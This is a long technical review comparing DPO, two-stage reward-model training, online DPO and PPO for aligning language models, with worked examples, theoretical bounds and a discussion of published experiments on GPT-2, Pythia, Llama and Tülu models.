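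The same thing happens in Gopalan and colleagues' example. With pairs sampled from the current policy at β = 2, DPO settles at θ = −0.28 and a mean true reward of 2.10, regardless of the counts in the original dataset.

Fresh comparisons don't always work, though. Shi and colleagues return to the case of two equally good responses, each with a reward of 12, keeping β = 1 and the same limits on θ. Online DPO stays at θ = 0, where J is 8.0, while two-stage training reaches 9.9. The policy at θ = 0 is uniform, so it samples all pairs equally often and the pushes in each direction still cancel. They prove this result for PILAF, a sampling rule designed to make online DPO's steps resemble steps that increase J.

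Online DPO also uses labels that the other two methods don't have. Developers could instead use those labels to refit the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did, so these examples are better evidence for collecting fresh comparisons than for doing without a reward model.

### Why the policy has the harder target

A language model's policy has a more complicated function to learn than the reward model does, because it chooses one token at a time. The policy may therefore be the one that is too limited, even when the reward model is much smaller, as in InstructGPT.

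A reward model scores a complete response, whereas the policy has to set the probability of each token before it knows how the response will end. Shi and colleagues write the best policy as

π*(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)·exp(q*(y_t | x, y_<t)/β).

For the last token, q* is the true reward of the whole response. For any earlier token it is

q* = β log E[exp(q*(next token)/β)],

where the average is over the next token under the reference policy. So q* for an early token depends on everything the reference policy might write afterwards.

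In a task with two-token responses, suppose the reward is 1 if the second token is correct and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gets the second token right 10% of the time when the first token is A and 60% of the time when it is B. The reward model only has to check the second token. With β = 1, the policy has to learn that q* is log(0.9 + 0.1e) = 0.16 for A and log(0.4 + 0.6e) = 0.71 for B, and raise the odds of B against A by a factor of 1.73. If the reference policy were better at continuing from A, this factor would change even though the reward stayed the same.

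Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be too limited than a reward model of the same size. They also prove that DPO can need more comparisons even when both networks are adequate, a result related to the experiment in the next section.

Two-stage training has to produce the same kind of policy as DPO, so it does not avoid the harder target, but it does divide the work. Human comparisons have to determine only the score of a complete response. The second stage can then sample as many responses as the compute budget allows to learn which early tokens lead to high scores. DPO has to infer both the scores and the effects of early tokens from the original comparisons. The advantage of two-stage training depends on the reward being fairly simple to recognise, which is more plausible for politeness than for the correctness of a long argument.

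### The GPT-2 experiments

Shi and colleagues tested the four combinations with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of model responses. They used the scores of an existing GPT-2-large reward model for harmlessness as the true rewards. For each pair, the DPO loss used the exact preference probability implied by those rewards, so the labels had no random noise.

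The true rewards served as the strong reward model. The weak reward model was the fine-tuned model with an added scoring layer, and only that layer and the last block of the network were trained on safety comparisons. All of the strong policy's parameters were trainable, while the first half of the weak policy's blocks were frozen. Each setting was run three times, with 10,000 prompts for training and 2,000 for evaluation.

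Both methods differed from their usual forms. The DPO runs were online, with both responses in a pair coming from the current policy. The two-stage runs replaced PPO with a regression, which also samples pairs from the current policy and minimises

E[((r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) − (h(y) − h(y′)))²].

If the sampling distribution is held fixed at each step, the gradient of this loss points in the direction that increases J. The regression is therefore a reasonable way to test the theory and is more stable than PPO, but the results exclude any errors PPO would have added.

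The outcomes broadly matched the predictions. Two-stage training did better with a strong reward model and a weak policy, while DPO did better whenever the reward model was weak. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage when both were weak to their reward model being weaker than their policy. When both were strong, they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, and two-stage training gained a clear advantage as the scale increased. The theory predicts a tie only at the exact optimum. Before training reaches it, large rewards push preference probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the logistic curve is nearly flat, and online DPO's steps become a poorer approximation to steps that increase J.

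This last result makes the weak-policy test harder to interpret. If two-stage training can win with two strong networks because its steps are better, some of its advantage with a weak policy may have the same cause. It would be more informative to measure how much freezing half the network widens the gap between the methods, at the same reward scale, than to see which method wins.

The experiment with the weak reward model has a similar problem. Shi and colleagues limited how much of the network could learn, but they also trained it on a fixed dataset, apparently with that dataset's own safety labels. DPO received the true preference probabilities on fresh responses throughout training. It could therefore have won partly because it had better information, and not only because the reward model had limited capacity. A cleaner test would train the reward model on the true probabilities too,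 and change only the number of trainable blocks.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, and they cite larger studies with consistent results. One is the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues. Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO beat PPO there because the reward model was weak, but DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward.

The experiments make it plausible that the predicted reversals occur in real networks and not only in three-response examples, but they provide little evidence about how large the differences would be in a current model. Freezing half of a small network limits it severely, and nobody can directly measure how far a fully trained large model is from being able to represent π*. Parameter counts don't measure this either, since the larger network also has the harder function to learn. A developer choosing between the methods can check the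 reward model's accuracy on fresh responses from the policy, but the theory provides no comparable test for whether the policy is the limited network.

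## Why two stages can need less data: a controlled summarisation experiment

In the examples so far, DPO and two-stage training give different results because one network can't express what it has to learn, however many comparisons it is trained on. But two-stage training can also beat DPO when both networks have the same size and start from the same weights. This is puzzling, because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it. The second stage adds no new information about preferences, since the same reward model labels every response the policy samples. DPO learns from the comparisons directly, so two-stage training should at best match it.

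Swamy and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to find out why two-stage training often helps. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that two-stage training needs less data when judging a response is easier than writing one.

### When the reward model should make no difference

The simplest form of the equivalence theorem leaves out the reference policy and sets β to 1. It replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is larger when a policy spreads its probability over more responses. The only functions the reward models can express are the log-probabilities, log π(y), of the available policies, and they can express all of these.

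Let π̂ be the policy whose log-probabilities best fit the comparisons. The reward model minimises the same loss over the same functions, so r̂(y) = log π̂(y). The second stage then maximises

Σ π(y) log π̂(y) − Σ π(y) log π(y) = −KL(π ‖ π̂),

which reaches its maximum of zero when π = π̂. Two-stage training therefore ends at the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

This holds however poorly the comparisons cover the possible responses, provided both stages reach their exact optimum. The version for DPO, which includes a reference policy, also requires the policy class to contain the policies that would fit best if any distribution were allowed. This requirement is strong when most pairs have only one label, because the best-fitting margins are then often infinite.

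Several functions may also fit the comparisons equally well. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods then have the same set of best policies. But training returns only one policy from that set, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that both methods will return the same one.

### The experiment

Swamy and colleagues tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models. They fine-tuned each model on about 117,000 human-written summaries, then trained it with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. For two-stage training, they made a reward model by adding one linear layer to the same fine-tuned model and fitting it to the same comparisons.

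For the second stage, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and kept the best and worst as a preferred and a rejected response. They then trained the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss and the same settings as before, so only the training pairs differed. Had they used PPO, a difference in results could have come from the optimiser. The paper calls their procedure online DPO, but it gets no new labels from the true reward, unlike the online DPO in Shi and colleagues' examples.

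GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. Swamy and colleagues report these win rates, from three runs of each method:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes through the comparisons | 52.2% | – |
| Two-stage, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
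| Two-stage, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Two-stage training beat DPO by about six percentage points at both sizes, with both methods starting from the same fine-tuned model and taking the same number of policy-training steps. With 600 posts, a single win rate varies by about two points by chance, so the gap is probably real, but small differences in the table may be noise.

The smaller model's DPO policy also improved from 49.7% to 59.3% when it trained on the reward model's choices. A second pass through the human comparisons raised it only to 52.2%. The reward model had apparently learned something from the comparisons that the DPO policy had not.

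DPO was a strong baseline. Swamy and colleagues tuned it at length, and their 2.8-billion-parameter DPO policy scored about ten points higher than Song and colleagues' policy of the same size, although a different version of GPT-4 judged the latter. To check that the advantage of two-stage training didn't come only from GPT-4o's biases as a judge, they also measured how well each policy fitted the comparisons, with a penalty for its KL divergence from the reference policy. Two-stage training improved on DPO by this measure too.

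The theorem's second stage uses the sizes of the reward model's margins, but the experiment's second stage keeps only the best and worst of 25 summaries. The experiment also labels each pair without noise, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, whereas human labels on similar pairs often conflict. Some of the gain could come from this clearer training signal.

### Five explanations that fall short

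Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations for the gap, including their own. One is that responses from the current policy are valuable because they reveal its mistakes. The researchers object that the labels for these responses come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons. Given that model, a developer with unlimited computing power could work out the best policy without sampling anything. This shows that the samples add no information about preferences, but they might still make the existing information easier to use.

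Another explanation is that DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference policy. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs broader coverage for this reason. Swamy and colleagues reply that adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples, as in HyPO, doesn't close the whole gap. They also point out that SimPO, a DPO-like method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.

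Swamy and colleagues' further argument, that both methods in their experiment used the same regulariser, is weaker. DPO's loss restrains the policy only on the responses in its training pairs. In the two-stage runs, those pairs came from the policy being trained, so the same loss could restrain it more effectively. They accept that regularisation contributes to the gap, but their tests don't measure how much.

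Finding a solution might instead be harder with DPO. Redundant examples can make it easier, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues also sampled and labelled summaries for the posts in the fine-tuning set, nearly tripling the second stage's data by their count. The win rate barely changed. If redundant examples were the main source of the benefit, adding more should have helped, although the original 93,000 pairs may already have provided most of that benefit.

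The human comparisons covered summaries from many different policies, and reward models might also make better use of such varied data than policies do. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, sampling both summaries in each pair from the fine-tuned model and having GPT-4o pick the better one. A second stage starting from the DPO policy still improved on it, so varied data can't be the whole explanation.

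However, the second stage that started from the fine-tuned model only matched DPO in this test. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because that stage amounts to relabelling similar samples with a reward model instead of GPT-4o. But the result fits poorly with their explanation, which predicts an advantage for two-stage training whatever the source of the pairs. The six-point gap disappeared once DPO had comparisons from its own starting policy, so part of DPO's disadvantage in the main experiment may come from training on other policies' summaries.

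The last of the five explanations is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues cite Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well than an ordinary reward model. That comparison changes two things at once, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens and also depends on a reference policy. To separate them, Swamy and colleagues trained three scorers from the same model on the same comparisons:

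| Scorer | Score for a complete response | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Output of one added layer | Highest |
| Token-sum model | Sum of the policy's token log-probabilities | Middle |
| DPO's implicit reward | The same sum, relative to the reference policy | Lowest |

They then used each scorer to pick the best of N summaries sampled from the fine-tuned or DPO policy. As N grew, the win rates of the chosen summaries followed the same order.

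The ordinary reward model does generalise better to unfamiliar responses, but it was already more accurate on new comparisons of the familiar kind. The explanation therefore leaves open why the same network, trained on the same data, learns preferences better when it produces one score for the whole response.

### A simple scorer and a complicated policy

Swamy and colleagues argue that the score is often a simpler function than the policy it implies. In their example of a maze, a scorer only has to learn that a good route reaches the goal without passing through a wall, and it can learn this by comparing a few successful routes with almost anything else. A policy has to learn the best direction to move from each square, so it needs examples from all over the maze.

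A language model's policy has a harder task than a reward model because it must choose each token before the rest of the response exists. The same difficulty affects DPO's implicit reward.

This doesn't yet explain why a simpler function should need less data. If the reward model and the policy can express the same functions, the standard statistical argument, which is based on the number of functions a learner must choose between, implies that both need the same amount of data. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that training a network by gradient descent finds simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network could express complicated ones. They cite several lines of research suggesting this, but their experiments don't test it separately.

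Under that assumption, the result no longer conflicts with the equivalence theorem. Many functions fit a limited set of comparisons almost equally well. Reward-model training would tend to produce one that is simple as a score for a complete response, and the second stage would derive the policy implied by that score. DPO would tend to produce a policy that is simple as a set of token choices, which may differ from the two-stage policy.

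Swamy and colleagues also prove that, if the second stage is exact, direct fitting would match two-stage training if it could search only among policies that are optimal for simple scores. The only practical way they know to impose that restriction is to fit a simple score first and then optimise a policy against it.

As evidence that scoring summaries is simple, Swamy and colleagues compared reward models of different sizes. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models helped, but their models covered a thousandfold range of sizes. Swamy and colleagues' models covered only a fivefold range, from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and noise in the human labels could also have limited them all equally.

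### Tasks where judging is no easier

If this explanation is right, two-stage training should lose its advantage when scoring a response is as hard as writing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first variation made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, which left the policy few choices to plan. GPT-4o wrote the summaries for the training pairs, picked the better one in each pair and judged the results on 6,000 posts. A second stage added at most about one percentage point to the DPO policy's win rate, compared with between four and ten in the main experiment.

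They then made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a specific human-written one. A scorer would need to know the human-written summary of each post, and a policy with that knowledge could copy it. The second stage gave no improvement here, but an extra pass of DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

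Both results match the prediction. They also show that training on the best and worst of 25 samples doesn't always beat DPO, so the sharper labels are less likely to explain the main result.

But other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the comparisons cover them better and DPO should have less trouble with unseen responses. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been inaccurate, since it had to guess the wording of summaries it couldn't see. A second stage can't gain much from a poor reward model, whether or not writing is harder than judging. A more convincing test would vary how hard the writing is while keeping coverage and reward-model accuracy the same.

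If this explanation is right, the gap should also disappear with enough comparisons, because they would eventually determine the policy's choices everywhere. Swamy and colleagues trained both methods on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points. The table of win rates, from a later version of the paper, shows a gap about half as large, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They conclude that even the full dataset is far too small for DPO to catch up. That is possible, but then the test could not have contradicted the prediction.

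The explanation could be weakened if two-stage training kept a clear advantage on a task where good responses are no harder to write than to score. Swamy and colleagues also expect a larger gap on tasks with many steps, such as long conversations or work by AI agents, because early choices depend on more of what follows. If the gap didn't grow on such tasks when the reward models were equally accurate, their account would lose much of its support.

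### Counting features

Nika and colleagues compare the data requirements mathematically. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences, exact optimisation and true rewards between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features, and the logarithm of the policy's probability is a weighted sum of d_P known features, apart from a constant for each prompt. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the errors from having only n comparisons are

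√(d_R/n) for two-stage training,

d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Loss here is the shortfall in mean true reward from the best possible policy, ignoring the KL penalty. Both methods therefore also lose some reward because the penalty holds the policy back, and the upper bound on this loss shrinks as β falls. Two-stage training can make β very small without increasing its overall bound, but DPO's bound has β in the denominator, so a very small β increases it.

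With 1,000 features for both the reward and the policy, and β = 0.1, the formulas give:

| Comparisons | Two-stage training | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Two-stage training has the smaller error when data are scarce, and DPO does when they are plentiful. If the policy had 10,000 features instead of 1,000, the two methods' errors would be equal at 10 million comparisons instead of 100,000. Nika and colleagues argue that the reward may well have fewer features than the policy in tasks with several steps. Their argument agrees with Swamy and colleagues' explanation.

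DPO's advantage with plentiful data is less certain than it appears in the table. The small-error formula from the three-answer example gives two-stage training a penalised loss of about Var(e)/(2β). With good coverage, the variance of the reward error is roughly proportional to d_R/n, so the loss is roughly proportional to d_R/(βn), the same form as DPO's. Zhao, Ye and colleagues proved that two-stage training can achieve this faster 1/n rate. At a fixed β, the two losses then differ mainly in the number of features.

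The choice of β leads to a similar conclusion. Nika and colleagues find that DPO's bound is best when β is about √(d_P/n), which makes its statistical error √(d_P/n). This error has the same form as their bound for two-stage training, with policy features in place of reward features.

The formulas also leave out a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover each feature. This factor would be enormous in Zhu and colleagues' example, where only one comparison reveals how much an invented source lowers the reward. DPO's bound holds only above a minimum number of comparisons, which rises as β falls. The table therefore illustrates how the errors scale, but a developer can't use it to decide how many comparisons to collect.

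The result changes if the reward model can't express the true reward. Suppose its best possible scores are wrong by up to ε on any response. The bound for two-stage training then has an extra constant term of 2ε, which more data can't remove. With ε = 0.05, this term is 0.1, as large as the whole statistical error at 100,000 comparisons. DPO's extra term is no larger than 2ε. If the reward model is limited but the policy class is adequate, DPO has the advantage because developers can shrink its extra term by lowering β as the data grow, provided the relevant KL divergence stays bounded.

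### A reward with few relevant features

Nika and colleagues' bounds favour the method with fewer features to learn. Shi and colleagues show that two-stage training can need less data even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of features and both can represent their targets exactly.

In their example, each response has two tokens, a and b. The true reward is

r(a, b) = β[s·ψ(a) + g(a, b)],

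where ψ(a) is a list of d features of the first token and s gives their weights. Only k of these weights are not zero, so the reward is sparse. The other term, g(a, b), is a feature of the complete response, equal to a value for b plus v·ψ(a). Unlike s, the list v can have many non-zero weights.

A reward model reads g directly from the finished response, so it only has to learn s. The policy has to choose a before b exists. It must therefore take into account how a will affect g, and its best first-token probabilities are

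π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp[(s + v)·ψ(a)].

In Shi and colleagues' example, the reference policy chooses b in the same way whatever a is, so averaging over b adds only a constant. DPO has to learn s + v from the comparisons, and this sum is generally not sparse even though s is. Two-stage training learns s from the comparisons, and the second stage works out the effect of v without more human labels. Both methods start with the correct weights for the second token.

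Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the margins of the compared pairs. Up to constant factors, a reward model limited to k non-zero weights has an error of at most k·log(d)/n. Once n is large enough, any method of fitting DPO's policy has a worst-case error of at least about d/n.

With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, and 10 million comparisons, the reward model's error is about 10 × 6.9 / 10,000,000, or 0.000007, while DPO's is about 0.0001. DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons to match the reward model.

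This advantage depends on finding the 10 relevant features. The estimator in the proof finds the best set of at most k features, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of 10. Shi and colleagues also analyse a practical method that penalises the total size of the weights, but its guarantee is √(k·log(d)/n), or about 0.0026 here, which is worse than DPO's figure. Whenever n is large enough for the lower bound on DPO's error to apply, the practical method's guarantee is no better than d/n. The method may still work well, but the theorem doesn't prove that it beats DPO.

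Real rewards may also be less sparse than in this calculation. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with a frozen reward-model network in which an effective reward used 4.2% to 7.5% of the features. With 4,096 features, the formulas would then give the reward model a 1.6- to 2.9-fold advantage.

The guarantees for the final policies are closer together. Measured by the penalised objective J, and again ignoring constants, two-stage training loses at most about 0.08 with the 10 million comparisons, while DPO's worst-case loss is at least 0.1. With 100 million comparisons, the upper bound for two-stage training is about 0.03 and the lower bound on DPO's worst-case loss is 0.01, so the bounds no longer show which is better.

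These losses aren't directly comparable with Nika and colleagues', which measure plain reward against the best possible policy. Swamy and colleagues' win rates differ from both because they count only whether a summary wins, not how much better it is. All three results indicate that learning a reward can take less data, but their numbers can't be combined into one estimate of how much less.

### Implicit rewards as judges

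Shi and colleagues also compared the two ways of learning a reward in a real network. They trained GPT-2-large as an ordinary reward model and as a DPO policy, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The comparisons had one set of labels for which response was better overall and another for which was safer. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model, used the same settings and reached at least 85% accuracy on their training data.

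With fewer comparisons, the ordinary reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both sets of labels. This supports the claim that reward models need less data, since both scorers had fitted their training comparisons fairly well. But the experiment doesn't show that sparsity was the reason, because Shi and colleagues didn't vary how many features mattered. It also tested only how well the two methods score summaries, not the policies they produce.

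The same pattern appears in larger models. Shi and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, in which DPO learned the reward less well than an ordinary reward model did. Those experiments used UltraFeedback and RewardMATH, so the finding isn't limited to summaries or safety.

It is less clear that the difficulty of writing good responses makes DPO rank responses badly. Suppose the reference policy produces a correct proof once in a trillion attempts, and DPO makes that proof 100 times more likely while leaving a flawed proof's probability unchanged. With β = 0.1, the correct proof's implicit reward is higher than the flawed proof's by 0.1 × log(100), or about 0.46. DPO then ranks the two proofs correctly, although the trained policy would still almost never write the correct one.

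Getting the size of the margin right is harder. If the true margin were 1, DPO would have to raise the odds of the correct proof against the flawed one by a factor of 22,000. If the policy started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing the correct proof, it would still rarely write it after that increase. A policy's implicit rewards can therefore be accurate for responses it can't produce, so the difficulty of writing doesn't by itself explain why implicit rewards are less accurate.

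Swamy and colleagues compared three scorers and found that accuracy fell when the score became a sum over tokens, and fell again when it also depended on the reference policy. The form of the score may therefore matter as well as the difficulty of the task. If so, DPO's implicit reward could be less accurate than an ordinary reward model even on tasks where good responses are easy to write.

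## Large comparisons of PPO and DPO, and the role of reward-model accuracy

Swamy and colleagues compared DPO with two-stage training on one kind of task. Larger comparisons from 2024 covered dialogue, safety, mathematics and programming, and mostly favoured PPO. But replacing DPO with PPO adds a separate reward model, samples responses from the current policy, and changes the optimiser. A developer who wants PPO's advantage with less compute needs to know which of these changes produces it.

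### PPO after careful tuning

In early 2024, OpenAI used PPO for ChatGPT, while many of the best academic results came from DPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether DPO was really better or researchers were running PPO badly. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on dialogue, and Code Llama models with up to 34 billion parameters on programming problems.

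They made three changes to a basic version of PPO. They rescaled the advantages in each batch to a common spread, used larger batches, and slowly moved the reference policy towards the current one. The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue. The last column gives the share of introductory problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved with at least one of five programs.

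| Method | Dialogue score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% |
| DPO | 0.611 | – |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% |

Even basic PPO beat both versions of DPO on dialogue, so tuning made little difference to the comparison. On programming, basic PPO solved fewer than half as many problems as the model it started from, and a researcher who tested only that version would have concluded that DPO was better.

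GPT-4 also compared the dialogue responses directly. It preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with ties for the rest.

In the programming experiments, the reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, so there was no learned reward model and no error from fitting one. The results show that PPO can make good use of a nearly perfect reward, but not how well it works with an imperfect one. PPO's advantage also depended on the size of the policy. With 7 billion parameters, the PPO policy solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, while the fine-tuned model solved 30.0%.

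On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, PPO raised the success rate from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero and left the model writing meaningless fragments of code. The DPO training data consisted of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which may have been very different from the model's own.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of such a mismatch using SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and safety. Their starting model, a Llama 2 fine-tuned on general instructions, gave safe responses 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from SafeRLHF itself, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs whose responses had the same safety label raised the rate to as much as 95.8%, but made the responses less helpful.

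Iterative DPO did better still. In each round, the team sampled new responses from the latest policy, labelled them with a learned reward model and ran DPO again. After four rounds, 99.9% of responses were safe. Fresh responses therefore fixed DPO's safety problem, but its helpfulness score was only −2.96, compared with 4.47 for PPO from the same starting model.

### How much the data, algorithm, reward model and prompts matter

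In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on more varied data. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. For each of five preference datasets, they used the same comparisons to train the DPO policy and PPO's reward model.

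PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. Its mean advantage was 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The safety lead depended on one dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena. Training on those votes lowered safety scores under both methods, to 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average.

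The choice of data made a bigger difference. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 datasets, and the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which a language model rates responses on several separate qualities. The table shows the results as they built up their best recipe.

| Step | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
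| Fine-tuning only | 56.8 | – |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +4.2 |
| PPO on the same data | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| A 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of 13 billion | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| Extra mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

Of the 6.0 points gained by the best model, about 70% came from DPO on good data, 20% from switching to PPO and 10% from the larger reward model. These shares are rough, because the first step combines the benefit of good data with the benefit of preference training itself. DPO on HH-RLHF, the best of the human-labelled datasets, scored 58.1, which is 2.9 points lower than DPO on UltraFeedback. The shares could also change if the steps came in a different order.

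Prompts mattered more when the goal was narrow. When the team trained only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy on that benchmark rose from 46% to 62% for the best policy trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. PPO can use such prompts without new human labels.

The team repeated the comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO scored 64.1, PPO with a reward model of the same size 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model 65.8. (One sentence in the paper describes DPO as the better method here, but these scores show the opposite.)

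### Separating the reward model, the sampling and the optimiser

The main comparisons by Xu and Ivison change all three ingredients together. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss throughout to keep the optimiser the same. Their offline policies trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs. For the online policies, they fitted a preference model to those pairs, then used it to label new pairs sampled from the current policy. The policies and preference models had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model supplied the "true" preferences.

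On all four datasets, the online policies had a higher peak win rate than the offline policies, and they generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Tuning can't explain this advantage, because the team tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs.

They then saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on these pairs in random order. The responses, labels and loss were unchanged, but the pairs no longer came from roughly the current policy. On three of the four datasets, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original fixed pairs, so broader coverage of possible responses cannot alone explain the benefit of online training on those datasets. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses need to be recent but not perfectly up to date.

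This supports the possibility, which Swamy and colleagues' argument left open, that fresh responses can make training more effective without adding any information about preferences. The timing of the responses mattered more than their quality. Offline training on pairs from a much better policy barely improved on the starting model.

But the order of the data isn't always so important. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only trains the policy to imitate the preferred response, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the shuffled pairs also closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks, while the results on the third were less clear.

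Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a similar test on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The same existing reward model scored the responses in every run, while the sampling changed. In offline DPO, all the responses came from the starting policy, while in the other DPO runs they came from a copy of the policy that the team updated every ten training steps, every five or every step.

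The team also tested GRPO, a variant of PPO. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, so it needs no value function. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares responses.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6% |
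| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 75.2% |

Sampling fresh responses raised DPO's score by about 30 points, while switching from online DPO to GRPO lowered it by 8. The pattern was similar on mathematics problems with checkable answers, but the differences were smaller. Offline DPO solved 53.7% of Math500 problems, while online DPO and GRPO both solved between 58% and 59%.

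The comparison of optimisers is imperfect because DPO used only the best and worst response to each prompt, whereas GRPO used all the scores. It still suggests that online DPO can replace a reinforcement-learning algorithm with little drop in performance. Updating the sampling policy every ten steps also worked nearly as well as updating it at every step, and developers can generate the responses for those ten steps in parallel.

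Here is what each comparison changes:

| Comparison | Separate reward model | Sampling | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO (Xu and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues) | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| PPO and iterative DPO on dialogue (Xu and colleagues) | Both have one | Differs in how often it updates | Differs |
| Online and offline IPO (Tang and colleagues) | Differs | Differs | Same |
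| Original and shuffled order (Tang and colleagues) | Same | Differs | Same |
| Online and offline DPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Same | Differs | Same |
| Online DPO and GRPO (Lanchantin and colleagues) | Same | Same | Differs |

None of these comparisons changes only the reward model. The closest test is Swamy and colleagues' best-of-N comparison of an ordinary reward model with DPO's implicit reward, but they did not follow it with policy training. A fuller test would run online DPO twice, once with labels from a reward model and once with labels from an offline DPO policy's implicit reward.

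### Results on newer models

More recent comparisons show smaller differences between PPO and DPO. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu 3 8B, a successor to the model in Ivison's study, using PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks. An existing DPO version scored 60.3, and the best PPO version scored 60.7. That 0.4-point lead is probably too small to matter, especially since the team reported the best checkpoint from several PPO settings.

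*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports average scores over eight kinds of task. With Llama 3.2 3B, DPO scored 6.45, the base model 6.33 and PPO 6.23. With SmolLM 3B, PPO scored 4.94, the base model 4.84 and DPO 4.70. The choice of algorithm made little difference on these models, and neither algorithm reliably improved on the base model.

The choice of method can therefore depend on convenience. *StatLLaMA* (2026) first tried GRPO on a small model for statistics, found it unstable and complex, and switched to DPO. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, so the results may not apply to them.

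### Accuracy and the spread of scores

A reward model's accuracy depends only on whether each margin has the right sign. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly, so the most accurate model may not be the best one to choose.

Suppose a policy gives answers A and B about half the time each, and a third answer, C, once in a million times. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. Reward model 1 gives these scores, and reward model 2 gives 1, 0.98 and −1. Both rank every pair correctly, and both have scores ranging from −1 to 1. But the policy almost never produces C, so nearly all its training signal comes from the margin between A and B, which is 1 for the first model and 0.02 for the second.

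If we train the policy by following the exact gradient of the average score, with no KL penalty and a separate parameter for each answer, the probability p of answer A rises at a rate of 2p²(1 − p)² times the margin. Raising p from 50% to 75% takes 2.4 units of time with reward model 1 and about 122 with reward model 2.

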